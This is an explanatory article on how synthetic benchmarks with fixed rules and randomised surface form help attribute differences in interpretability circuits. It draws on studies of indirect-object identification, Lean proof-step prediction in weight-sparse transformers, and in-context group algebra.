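# Synthetic benchmarks with fixed rules and randomised surface form: how they tie differences inside models to experimental choices

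## Why a difference between two models is hard to attribute, and what the design offers

Mechanistic interpretability research studies the parts inside a neural network to work out how it computes its answers. Much of this work compares networks, such as a dense one with a sparse one, or the same one before and after further training. A synthetic benchmark with fixed rules and randomised surface form is a tool for such comparisons. A program called the generator writes every test example, keeping the rules that decide the correct answer the same while randomly varying names, order, layout and irrelevant details.

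Synthetic benchmarks are designed to help researchers explain differences inside models. Suppose two networks solve the same task, but researchers identify different internal parts as responsible in each. The cause may be the test examples, if they differed slightly between the networks. It may be a difference in the networks' architecture, training data or random starting weights. Or the networks may work alike, and the researchers' method may have picked out different parts of each. Both networks answer correctly in all these cases, so researchers cannot identify the cause from the answers alone.

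### Circuits, ablation and patching

Most of these networks are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) neurons transform the information at a single position. A circuit is a small set of these components and their connections that still produces a chosen behaviour when researchers switch off the rest of the network.

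Ablation switches a component off by replacing its activity with a neutral value. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that using zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activity of earlier ones. The paper instead used mean ablation, which replaces a component's activity with its average over a set of reference examples. This keeps whatever is constant across those examples and removes whatever varies, so the choice of examples affects what is measured.

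Activation patching is more targeted. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its internal activity, runs it on "The Colosseum is in", then repeats the second run with one component's activity replaced by the stored version. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries some information about the landmark. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying from the original prompt into the altered one tests whether a component is enough to restore the answer, while copying the other way tests whether the model needs it. If either of two heads is enough on its own, disabling them one at a time doesn't change the answer, so both look unimportant. Wang and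 colleagues found heads of this sort, which take over only when the usual heads are disabled.

Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit reproduces. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common definition:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and for a wrong one, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit intact, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Scores above 1 and below 0 also occur.

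### Rule and wording in one sentence

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should end with "Mary". This task is called indirect-object identification, and its rule is to give whichever of the two names appears only once. Wang and colleagues studied it in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, using 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. They traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of these detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

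The templates gave much control over the test sentences but none over how GPT-2 had learned the rule. It learned from ordinary text, where the rule always appears together with grammar, name order and familiar phrasing, and nobody has listed the separate skills the task needs.

This mixture complicates the choice of comparison prompt. In "Mary and John … John", the answer is Mary, the first name in the sentence. Changing the repeated name, to give "Mary and John … Mary", changes the answer to John and also moves it to second place. Patching between these two prompts finds heads that carry the name and heads that carry only its position. If the opening names are swapped too, giving "John and Mary … Mary", the answer is still John, but it comes first, as in the original. A head that carries only position then behaves identically in both runs, so patching misses it. With three unrelated names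 ("Alice and Bob … Charlie"), patching also finds the heads that register whether any name is repeated. Heimersheim and Nanda tabulate these and other cases for this one task.

Paired prompts from one template differ only in the names, whereas prompts from two templates can differ at nearly every token, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out. Copying activations between templates therefore removes information about grammar as well as names, and a head that tracks grammar may then look necessary for finding the indirect object. Wang and colleagues averaged only over sentences from the same template for this reason. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) cite the choice between swapping names and changing the template to motivate their own benchmark, in which small transformers predict the next step of a proof in the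 formal language Lean. Either comparison can be reasonable, but when their results differ, the model's correct answers do not show whether the difference comes from the mechanism or from what each comparison left unchanged.

Zhang and Nanda measured a discrepancy of this kind. They corrupted the repeated name in 500 prompts in two ways, by replacing it with the other name and by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, substitution identified one of the three name movers and neither of the two duplicate-detecting heads, while noise identified no name movers and one duplicate-detecting head. If two teams had each used one of these methods on a different model, they could easily have reported different circuits and attributed the difference to the models.

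The wording of the task examples also matters, even when the model and method stay fixed. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that kept the relation between input and answer but changed the syntax, complexity or domain. They extracted a circuit from each variant and tested it on the others. Across three models, circuits transferred in both directions for only 3 of 21 pairs of indirect-object variants, and for 43 of 136 pairs over all four tasks. Some of these failures reflect more than wording, since a third person in the sentence arguably changes the rule the model has to apply. In a task of completing repeated sequences, however, circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs. Wording can also change how a head works without changing its role. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites traces in which the same name-mover head carries entirely different signals under different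 templates.

### What the generator adds

The design separates the two ingredients before any model sees them. Each example is

$$x = \mathrm{render}(s, n)$$

where $s$ is the task structure, $n$ is the surface form, and render is the step of the generator that writes the text. For indirect objects, $s$ would specify that two people appear, that one of them acts, and that the other receives something. The names, their order, the place, the object and the template all belong to $n$. The structure fixes the answer up to renaming: the answer is "the person who did not act", and $n$ merely decides whether that person is Mary or Alice.

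A study has two arms, A and B, which might be two networks or two ways of analysing one network. Let $q(A, P)$ be the average of some internal measurement, such as circuit size, in arm A on examples drawn from a distribution $P$ of structures and surfaces. If each arm has its own distribution, the difference between them splits into two parts:

$$q(A,P_A) - q(B,P_B) = [\,q(A,P_A) - q(B,P_A)\,] + [\,q(B,P_A) - q(B,P_B)\,]$$

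The left-hand brackets contain the effect of the experimental factor on a common set of examples, and the right-hand brackets contain the part that comes from the examples alone. For natural text, the size of this second term is unknown. With a generator, the researcher can make $P_A$ and $P_B$ the same, which makes the term zero. The observed difference is then the factor's effect plus sampling noise from the particular examples drawn and extraction noise from the search for the circuit.

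The attribution requires equal distributions but not randomness. If both arms used the same fixed sentence, the subtraction would work just as well, but the result would apply only to that sentence, which a network could simply memorise. Random surfaces make the result about the rule in general, or at least across the surfaces in the generator. The effect still depends on $P$. For example, if a sparse network handles long names differently, a generator with more long names will show a different effect of sparsity.

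If a network handles different wordings by different mechanisms, averaging over random wordings may combine those mechanisms into one circuit, even though the network does not use them as a unit. Rai and colleagues showed that this can happen. Their circuit for arithmetic had a faithfulness of −0.17 on a task of matching objects to boxes, so the two tasks used different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit extracted from an even mixture of both tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes. The generator makes this problem easier to check for because it can record the surface form of every example, which lets the researcher sort the examples by format and extract a circuit from each group.

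### Conditions for the argument

Both arms of a comparison need examples with the same structures in the same proportions. If one sample has more proofs that combine several rules, the circuits found with it may be larger for that reason alone. Reusing identical examples is safest. In their main comparison of networks, Sheng and Fu match cases by task, circuit type and the random seed that generated the example.

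The surface form must also carry no information about which of the names drawn is the right answer. If every indirect-object sentence put the recipient first, as in "Mary and John … John", then "give the first name" would always be correct, and a circuit that implements this shortcut would look like one that implements the rule. Wang and colleagues' data contain both orders.

A comparison between two models can isolate the effect of one factor only if nothing else changes, and this is easy to get wrong. Sheng and Fu's supervised networks rescale activity between layers with RMSNorm, while the versions after reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers) use LayerNorm. A difference between the two stages could therefore come from the reward training or from the change in rescaling method. Comparisons among the reinforcement-trained networks avoid this problem because they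 all use LayerNorm.

Finally, comparing two models requires measuring the noise. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue that a circuit is an estimate and so has a variance. They found that a component's measured effect varies widely between inputs, and that small changes in the data or settings yield very different circuits. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same trained networks and compared the groups of connections that ranked highest. The Jaccard overlap (the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one) was 0.78 to 0.80, where perfect repeatability would give 1. Under those settings, an overlap of 0.79 between two different networks would therefore not be evidence that they differ.

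### Three kinds of factor

A difference is easiest to attribute when the researcher changes only how one frozen model is analysed. The weights stay the same, so training noise can't contribute, and the examples can be kept the same too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compares analysis choices in this way for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, which had recovered 87% of the full model's score gap in the original test. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised that figure substantially, while ablating at every token position, rather than only at those the circuit specifies, lowered it. Some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below zero.

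The network never changed, so it cannot have caused any of that movement, but the movement is not necessarily error. Zero ablation also removes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, so a circuit that still works under zero ablation must include that machinery. Mean ablation over sentences that all call for a name preserves it. Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology", which seems right, since two methods may disagree because they test different things.

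Testing a model choice, such as the random seed, the architecture or the share of weights held at zero, requires a second training run, which adds a source of variation. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams using the same architecture and data would end up with the same attention heads. If not, we can learn little about the task from a circuit found in a single training run. The parts of two models can also be hard to match. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) proposes, from experiments on small models, that models trained from two seeds can learn the same features up to a rotation of their internal coordinates. Comparing them part by part would then show differences even where they represent the same things. A single network may also contain several circuits that each preserve the behaviour.

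The remedy is to train several seeds under each condition and compare the difference between conditions with the difference between seeds. In Sheng and Fu's data, two dense networks that differed only in seed had an average overlap of 0.36 between their top groups of connections. The overlap was 0.55 for two networks with 75% of their weights at zero, and 0.16 for a dense network and a 75%-sparse one. Sparsity seems to change the selected connections more than a new seed does, but the 0.16 comes from a single pair of networks.

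Changes to the training data allow the weakest inference. Because the training distributions of $s$ or $n$ differ on purpose, the researcher must instead keep the distributions equal in the examples used to extract and compare circuits. Other things tend to change along with the data. Sheng and Fu gave every supervised run the same 5 billion tokens, so a network that saw more formats saw fewer examples of each. Average accuracy fell at most of the sparsity levels when they widened the range of formats. A network that has learned the task less well may have a different circuit for that reason alone.

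## Writing the rules and the generator: next-step prediction in Lean proofs

Sheng and Fu took their generator's rules from elementary logic. Their networks receive a few known facts and a statement to prove, and must output the next command of the Lean proof exactly as the generator would write it.

### Lean, proof states and tactics

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, with a built-in checker that accepts only valid proofs. The proof state at each point in a proof consists of the hypotheses (the facts available so far) and the goal (the statement still to prove). The user enters a command, called a tactic, and Lean either rejects it or updates the proof state. Samoylov and Vosoughi (2025) treat a Lean proof as a sequence of tactics applied to proof states.

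One of Sheng and Fu's simplest examples has this proof state:

`p, q, d : Prop; h_p : p, h_q : q, h_d : d ⊢ p ∧ q`

The first part declares three propositions, `p`, `q` and `d`. The entry `h_p : p` means `h_p` is a proof of `p`. The `⊢` separates the hypotheses from the goal, which here is "p and q". The correct tactic is `exact And.intro h_p h_q`. `And.intro` builds a proof of "A and B" from a proof of A and a proof of B, in that order, and `exact` submits the finished proof.

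To produce this line, a network has to recognise the "and", find each half of the goal among the hypotheses, and copy the names of the two matching proofs in the right order. The third hypothesis, `h_d`, is a distractor that stops a network from succeeding by copying every proof name it sees. The same structure with different names and a different order might be `x, k, t : Prop; h3 : t, h1 : k, h7 : x ⊢ k ∧ t`, and the answer would be `exact And.intro h1 h3`.

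A harder example keeps the same three hypotheses but changes the goal to `(p ∧ q) ∨ r`, "either p and q, or r". A proof of either side is enough to prove an "or" statement, using `Or.inl` for the left side or `Or.inr` for the right. No hypothesis proves `r`, so only the left side will work, and that is the goal of the first example. The answer applies `Or.inl` to the earlier proof, giving `exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)`.

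In every example that Sheng and Fu print, the tactic completes the proof. Their "next step" is therefore a complete one-line proof, and the network never has to continue from a proof state that its own tactic has changed.

### The nine tasks and their parts

Four of the tasks are atomic, meaning they need one rule, and five are compositional, meaning they combine rules. ID (identity) only requires the network to find the hypothesis that already proves the goal.

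| Task | Goal | Useful hypotheses | Target tactic | Atomic parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | p ∧ q | h_p, h_q | `exact And.intro h_p h_q` | |
| OR-L | p ∨ q | h_p | `exact Or.inl h_p` | |
| OR-R | p ∨ q | h_q | `exact Or.inr h_q` | |
| ID | p | h_p | `exact h_p` | |
| AND-OR | (p ∧ q) ∨ r | h_p, h_q | `exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)` | AND, OR-L |
| OR-AND | (p ∨ q) ∧ r | h_p, h_r | `exact And.intro (Or.inl h_p) h_r` | AND, OR-L |
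| AND-OR-AND | (p ∧ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) | h_p, h_q | `exact Or.inl (And.intro h_p h_q)` | AND, OR-L |
| NESTED-AND | (p ∧ q) ∧ r | h_p, h_q, h_r | `exact And.intro (And.intro h_p h_q) h_r` | AND, ID |
| NESTED-OR | (p ∨ q) ∨ r | h_p | `exact Or.inl (Or.inl h_p)` | OR-L, ID |

Sheng and Fu print worked examples for six of these tasks. The hypotheses and targets for OR-R, AND-OR-AND and NESTED-AND follow from the same rules. The table assumes the left-hand route for AND-OR-AND because Sheng and Fu list OR-L among that task's parts.

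Natural text can't provide the last column. A researcher can extract one circuit for AND, another for OR-L and a third for AND-OR, then count the components of the third that appear in neither of the others. AND-OR and OR-AND make a useful pair because they use the same two rules in opposite orders, so a difference between their circuits can't be due to one task needing a rule that the other doesn't.

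The list of parts is still partly a convention. NESTED-AND applies the "and" rule twice, and Sheng and Fu pair it with ID to cover the remaining hypothesis, but they leave ID out of the list for OR-AND, which also has a remaining hypothesis. More importantly, the list describes the task, not the network. A network might learn `Or.inl (And.intro` as a stock phrase, with no internal connection to the parts it uses for AND and OR-L alone.

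### Why each example has one correct string

Each example has a single target string, so scoring an answer only requires comparing it with that string. Sheng and Fu use this exact-match test to measure accuracy and to choose two of their three kinds of circuit. For those two, they switch off the components outside each candidate circuit and keep the candidate that most often reproduces the target.

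This works only if the generator leaves one route to a proof. Suppose the AND-OR example also contained a proof of `r`, called `h_r`. Then `exact Or.inr h_r` would be a valid answer, but the exact-match test would mark it wrong. An ablation that moved the network from one valid proof to the other would look like damage. Sheng and Fu note that `r` has no proof in the AND-OR task. Anyone extending the generator would need to enforce the same condition for every task and ensure that no distractor proves a proposition in the goal.

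Even when a proof can take only one route, Lean accepts more than one way of writing it. For example, `exact ⟨h_p, h_q⟩` also proves `p ∧ q`. Networks trained on this benchmark must therefore learn the generator's notation as well as the logic, and an exact-match score may understate how many valid proofs they can write.

Scoring with a proof checker avoids this problem. In *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025) trained language models to write multi-step proofs in Boolean logic and checked them with a program, so any valid proof counted. Their generator starts from a random goal and works backwards, choosing assumptions as it goes, so every proof it creates is valid. It can then replace each variable throughout with a random formula, giving a new problem with the same proof structure. They also count the variety of a model's valid proofs as evidence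 of reasoning.

A checker is a fairer test of how well a model reasons. For circuit extraction, the single string seems better because it gives a correct value for every output token. If an ablated network writes `Or.inr` where the target has `Or.inl`, it has lost the ability to choose the correct side of the disjunction. If it writes `h_d` instead of `h_p`, it has lost the ability to match each hypothesis to what it proves. A checker would reject both proofs without distinguishing the two errors.

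### Fresh examples and two test suites

The generator creates examples during training instead of drawing them from a stored list, which makes it harder for a network to memorise particular strings. How much harder depends on the number of ways to write each structure. If the generator has $M$ proposition names and uses $m$ of them, has $H$ hypothesis names and uses $k$, and can list the hypotheses in any order, the number of renderings is

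$$N = \frac{M!}{(M-m)!} \times \frac{H!}{(H-k)!} \times k!$$

Sheng and Fu's paper gives no pool sizes, so this illustration assumes 20 proposition names and 20 hypothesis names. The AND task with one distractor uses three propositions and three hypotheses, which gives 6,840 × 6,840 × 6, or about 281 million renderings. AND-OR uses one more proposition, which raises the count to about 4.8 billion. With five names of each kind, AND would have 21,600 renderings.

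These numbers matter because training is long. The networks take at most 128 tokens at a time, so the 5 billion tokens of a supervised run make about 39 million full windows. If each window held one example and the nine tasks had equal shares, training would include about 4.3 million AND examples. With 20 names of each kind, those examples would cover at most 1.5% of the possible renderings, so nearly every test example would be new. With five names, each rendering would appear about 200 times in training, so almost every test example would be a repeat. A study that relies on random names to rule out memorisation should therefore report how many names it draws from.

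However, a large number of examples doesn't guarantee variety. All 281 million AND examples share one layout, and Sheng and Fu's networks failed almost completely when the format changed. Reinforcement learning also provides less protection against memorisation, because it goes through the same 500 prompts ten times for each compositional task.

A generator also makes the analysis easier. Sheng and Fu use 100 examples per task to fit each circuit, and another 200 per task to compute the averages that replace ablated activity. For activation patching, they need pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, and they prefer pairs whose correct answers differ. A generator can keep drawing examples until it has enough of these pairs, which are laborious to find in ordinary text.

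To test accuracy, they draw two independent suites of 100 examples per task. If a network solves a task 70% of the time, its score on 100 examples has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so a lucky draw could make one network look noticeably better than another. After supervised training on the narrowest range of formats, average accuracy at one sparsity level was 68.5% on the first suite and 71.3% on the second. After reinforcement learning, the two suites agreed to within 0.6 points at every level. This agreement shows that the measurement is repeatable, but because both suites come from the same generator, it can't show that the networks handle anything outside it.

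### The networks

All the main networks use the same transformer design, with 8 layers and about 415.7 million parameters. Each layer has 128 attention heads, for a total of 1,024, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. Sheng and Fu chose a model large enough to learn the tasks at every sparsity level but small enough that they could extract circuits many times.

They train networks at five levels of sparsity, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights held at zero. Three random seeds at each level give 15 supervised networks for the training data with the narrowest range of formats, and further sets of networks use wider ranges. Training follows a curriculum in which the first 30% contains only simple tasks, the next 30% gradually mixes in the others, and the rest uses all nine. A second stage then applies reinforcement learning to the compositional tasks alone, with eight answers to each prompt.

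On the narrowest data, average accuracy after the supervised stage ranged from 59% for dense networks to 74% for networks with 90% of their weights at zero. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy at all five sparsity levels to between 93% and 99%. Sheng and Fu's main circuit comparison uses the dense and 75%-sparse networks after reinforcement learning.

The averages include at least one weak run. Sheng and Fu gave the dense network from one seed the correct earlier tokens at each step, which makes the task easier, but it still produced the full target for only 53.5% of AND-OR examples and 30% of NESTED-OR examples. The 75%-sparse network from the same seed scored at least 97.5% on all five compositional tasks. A dense network trained on different data, and tested before reinforcement learning, also scored exactly 53.5% on the same AND-OR examples. The two dense networks may have learned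 the same partial rule, but Sheng and Fu don't report which examples each got wrong. Comparing circuits on AND-OR at this seed would mean comparing a network that has learned the task with one that has only half learned it. In their main comparison, which uses another seed, Sheng and Fu analyse near misses separately from cases that both networks solve.

### Weight-sparse training

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron takes input from thousands of others and it is hard to isolate the few connections that matter for one behaviour. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI addressed this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers with most of their weights set to zero. After each update, they kept the largest weights and reset the rest to zero, so the network had to learn its task with few connections. Sheng and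 Fu follow the same procedure.

One of Gao and colleagues' circuits closes a quotation in computer code with the matching type of quote mark. An early layer produces one signal that a quote mark is present and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to predict the closing one. In an accompanying post, also titled *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that such circuits are often simple enough to draw in full on a whiteboard. He also wrote that weight-sparse models are extremely expensive to train and run, and that the method is unlikely ever to be used to train frontier models directly.

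Sheng and Fu used sparse training because it should give smaller circuits and because the level of sparsity is one of their experimental factors. The first benefit is modest in their data. When they pruned networks to the smallest circuit that stayed within a set loss, the circuits averaged about 42,000 components, roughly a quarter of those available and far too many to sketch by hand. That average includes both dense and sparse networks.

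A small circuit may also misrepresent the network it came from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates Gao and colleagues' main results on newly designed tasks and reports four lines of evidence that their pruning method can "find" circuits that the original model doesn't really contain. Sparse circuits are easier to read, but they still need to be tested.

### Earlier benchmarks built from rules

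Researchers have long used rule-based generators to test what networks can do. SCAN (Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, 2018) tests whether a network can translate commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. Because a small grammar produces every command, the researchers could leave chosen combinations out of training and test whether the network could still translate them. COGS (Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, 2020) applies the same idea to translating English sentences into logical formulas. RuleTaker tests deduction by giving a model facts and rules in simple English and having it judge whether a statement follows. Its successor, ProofWriter (2021), also requires the proof.

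These generators differ in how much they control. RuleTaker writes random formulas and then runs a logic solver to find what follows from them. Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, objected that this method doesn't let the researcher choose the deduction rules or the complexity of the proof. Their own generator builds the proof first, one randomly chosen rule at a time, and then fills in random statements such as "an earthquake occurs". It makes distractors by rearranging real facts, so that "A and B imply C" may appear beside "A and C imply B". It can also delete a needed fact to create a problem with no answer. Sheng and Fu's generator is much narrower, with nine fixed structures, but this lets them name the atomic parts of every compositional task.

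All these earlier benchmarks measured behaviour, usually by testing whether a model could handle combinations or proofs unlike those it had trained on. Sheng and Fu use the same kind of generator to study circuits. They use accuracy to identify which examples a network can solve, then compare the components they extract on those examples.

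## Randomising the surface form, and how this changes what a model learns

Sheng and Fu randomise names, order and distractors, but a generator can also vary the layout or what each token means. Each kind of randomisation removes a different cue that a network could follow instead of the rule. Some kinds also change how the network solves the task, so the choice of what to randomise can create differences between models.

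### What can vary, and what must stay fixed

A random change to an example is safe if the generator can work out what it does to the answer. Shuffling the hypotheses of a Lean proof leaves the target string as it was. Renaming symbols changes the target, but predictably:

$$g(\pi(x)) = \pi(g(x))$$

Here $g$ returns the correct answer to an example $x$, and $\pi$ renames symbols throughout. Renaming the example and then solving it must give the same result as solving it and then renaming the answer. A researcher can test this by rendering one structure many times, undoing each renaming and checking that every copy has the same answer.

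Random names stop a network from relying on a symbol's spelling. The Lean examples that Sheng and Fu print name each hypothesis after the proposition it proves, so `h_p` always proves `p`. If the training examples follow the same pattern, a network could find the right hypothesis by its last letter, without using the proposition after the colon.

Names also carry meaning for models trained on ordinary text. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a prompt that turns "twice x" into "x x" and then gives "twice a". A model could answer "a a" by following the pattern or by knowing English. A model that follows the pattern should still answer "a a" when "thrice" or the invented word "GBq3" replaces "twice".

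Two propositions in one example must not share a name, because that would turn `p ∧ q` into `p ∧ p`, which has a different structure. In pairs of prompts for activation patching, corresponding names should have the same number of tokens. If one name is a token longer, everything after it shifts by one position, and a researcher who copies activations position by position would put them in the wrong place.

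Randomising the order of a list removes cues from position, such as "the first hypothesis proves the left half of the goal". This works only when order doesn't affect the answer, as with hypotheses. Swapping the halves of `p ∧ q`, for example, would change the target. Adding unneeded hypotheses as distractors removes the cue that every hypothesis is useful, provided that none of them supplies a second valid answer.

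Varying the layout removes cues from punctuation and from fixed distances between parts of an example. Sheng and Fu's wider training sets include versions that put the goal before the hypotheses, use long names or write the proof state compactly. Every layout must contain the same information and have the same target. Layouts often differ in length, so patching is easier between two prompts with the same layout than across layouts.

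The strongest randomisation redraws the meaning of every token for each example. Random names in Lean leave `∧` and `∨` unchanged, so a network can store their meanings in its weights. If `∧` meant something new in every example, each example would have to show what it means. The assignment of meanings to tokens must therefore stay fixed within a sequence, no two meanings may share a token, and the sequence must contain enough evidence to determine the answer. Under those conditions, nothing the network has stored about a particular token can help it.

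### Algebra with tokens that change meaning

Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of this kind in *In-Context Algebra*. Their task uses finite groups. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The rule must be associative, meaning (xy)z always equals x(yz). One element, the identity, leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and each element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where 3 + 4 = 2 and the identity is 0.

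The training data draw on 11 groups. Eight are cyclic groups, which work like addition modulo each number from 3 to 10. The other three are dihedral groups, made up of the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square or a pentagon. In a dihedral group the order of combination can matter, so xy may differ from yx.

To write a sequence, the generator picks one or more groups with at most 16 elements in total. It then randomly assigns each element its own token from a vocabulary of 16. A single group of five elements has 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 = 524,160 possible assignments. The generator then draws 200 facts, such as `pp = e`, and writes them one after another. It chooses groups and assigns tokens again for each sequence, so only the equals sign and the comma keep their meaning. The main network has 4 layers with 8 attention heads each and learns by predicting the next token.

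One of Todd and colleagues' sequences, with repeated facts removed, shows how a solver can manage without knowing what any token stands for:

`pf = p, ee = n, ae = f, pp = e, pn = f, pe = ?`

Neither `pe` nor `ep` appears earlier, so there is no answer to copy. The candidates are `p`, `f`, `e`, `n` and `a`, the five tokens that the facts link. In a group, combining `p` with different elements always gives different results. The fact `pf = p` therefore rules out `p` as the answer, `pp = e` rules out `e`, and `pn = f` rules out `f`. Combining different elements with `e` on the right also gives different results, so `ee = n` rules out `n`, leaving only `a`.

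Addition modulo 5 confirms the answer. If `f` is 0, `p` is 1, `e` is 2, `a` is 3 and `n` is 4, all five facts hold, and `pe` is 1 + 2 = 3, which is `a`. The elimination did not use these numbers. In the next sequence, `p` might stand for 4, or for a reflection of a square.

### What the network learned

Most queries in the training data need no algebra. With 200 facts in a sequence, the network can answer about 90% of queries by copying an earlier fact, compared with 45% when there are 50 facts. The network may also have more than one way to answer a query. If a sequence contains `dc = c` and `dp = p` and then asks for `dp`, the network could copy the answer, or it could infer from `dc = c` that `d` is the identity.

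Todd and colleagues separated these possibilities with five test distributions, each supplying the facts that one method needs. The last four leave out exact repeats of the query, and the last three also leave out its reverse. The table gives the network's accuracy for a query `xy` at three sequence lengths.

| Method | Facts supplied | 50 facts | 100 facts | 200 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | The same fact, `xy = z` | 100% | 100% | 100% |
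| Commutative copying | The reversed fact, `yx = z` | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Identity recognition | A fact that reveals `x` or `y` as the identity | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Cancellation | All facts with `x` on the left or `y` on the right | 97% | 92% | 76% |
| Associativity | Facts that combine to give the answer | 60.2% | 56.5% | 40% |

Associativity lets a solver chain facts together. For example, `ab = c`, `bd = e` and `cd = f` imply `ae = f`, because a(bd) equals (ab)d.

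With 50 facts, the network scores between 97% and 100% on every method except associativity. Cancellation is much less reliable at 200 facts, the length of the training sequences. In a separate comparison of network sizes, the networks that learned the task scored between 52% and 88% on associativity, and one of the same size as the main network scored 86%. The main network's score of 60% is therefore weak evidence that reassigned tokens prevent transformers from learning associativity.

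To estimate how often each method could help, Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each and ran all five on random sequences. Averaged over sequence lengths, the two kinds of copying solved 80% of training queries and the three algebraic methods solved about another 10%. The network answered 92.4% correctly. On queries with nothing to copy, identity recognition solved 28.7%, cancellation 39.1% and associativity 16.9%. Together they solved 84.7%, compared with 87.3% for the network. Each program received only the queries that earlier ones had failed to solve, so these shares depend partly on the order in which the programs ran. Because similar totals don't show that the network uses the same methods, Todd and colleagues then intervened on its activity.

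#### The copying head

They patched one head at a time, at the final equals sign, from a sequence that contained the answer into one with nothing to copy. The average indirect effect is the mean change this causes in the probability of the target answer. It was 0.91 for head 3.6, in the last layer, and no more than 0.08 for any other head. Head 3.6 attends to the earlier answer and raises that token's score. Because the patch covered only the final position, the measurement could not detect heads that act at earlier positions.

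Head 3.6 is also the only head with a strong effect on commutative copying (0.48). When the sequence contained the reversed fact, the token that the head promoted most was correct 97% of the time in cyclic groups, where `xy` always equals `yx`, but only 32.5% of the time in dihedral groups. In dihedral groups, the head still promoted the token it attended to most in 97% of cases. It seems to copy whatever it attends to, whether or not reversing the fact is valid.

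#### Identity recognition

The network uses two heads to recognise identities. Head 3.1 raises the scores of both tokens in the query, and head 3.6 lowers the score of the one that earlier facts show to be the identity, which leaves the other token as the answer.

Todd and colleagues found a single direction in the last attention layer's activity that separates queries with an identity element from the rest. When they pushed the activity along this direction for 5,000 queries with no identity element, the network answered with one of the two query tokens 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand token look like the identity, the network chose the right-hand token 96.1% of the time. When the false fact made the right-hand token look like the identity instead, the network chose the left-hand token 79.6% of the time.

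Head 3.6 therefore promotes the token it finds when copying and suppresses it when recognising an identity. A study that compared these tasks by listing the heads involved would count head 3.6 as shared, even though its effects are opposite.

#### Cancellation

For cancellation, the network tracks which tokens are candidates and which ones the facts have ruled out. Head 3.2 attends mainly to the answers of facts with the same left token as the query, and head 3.4 to those with the same right token. Both heads lower the scores of these answers. In the worked sequence, head 3.2 would suppress `p`, `e` and `f`, and head 3.4 would suppress `n` and `f`.

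The researchers also found 16 directions in the layer's activity that carry the list of candidates. Swapping the activity along these directions between two sequences gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time, but they had trained the directions to produce those answers. The result shows that the activity contains the list in a compact form, but it seems to be weaker evidence than the head patching of how the network normally uses it.

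#### Transfer to unseen groups

The network also scored near-perfectly on three groups of eight elements unseen in training, even with nothing to copy. Structures that aren't groups give a more specific test of cancellation. In a finite quasigroup, every element appears exactly once in each row and column of the combination table, so cancellation works, but associativity may fail. With nothing to copy, the network's accuracy on quasigroups never rose above about 50%, but it reached 100% at around 50 facts on the queries that could be answered by cancellation alone. Accuracy was near zero on magmas, which can have any table.

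That pattern fits a network that has learned cancellation as a general rule. If it had only memorised the tables of its 11 training groups, it should have failed on these quasigroup queries too.

### Randomisation during training is a treatment

In earlier studies of arithmetic, each token kept a fixed meaning, and small transformers learned modular addition by representing the numbers as points around circles. This worked because a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it when it enters the network, can store its position on a circle. When tokens change meaning, `p` has the same embedding whether it stands for 1 or 4, so the embedding can't store a useful position. Todd and colleagues trained networks on tokens that change meaning, and these networks learned to copy, compare and eliminate symbols instead.

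The rules of addition modulo 5 are the same in both settings. If the change in surface form caused the change in strategy, then randomisation both prevents memorisation and affects which mechanism the network learns, and so which circuit a researcher will find.

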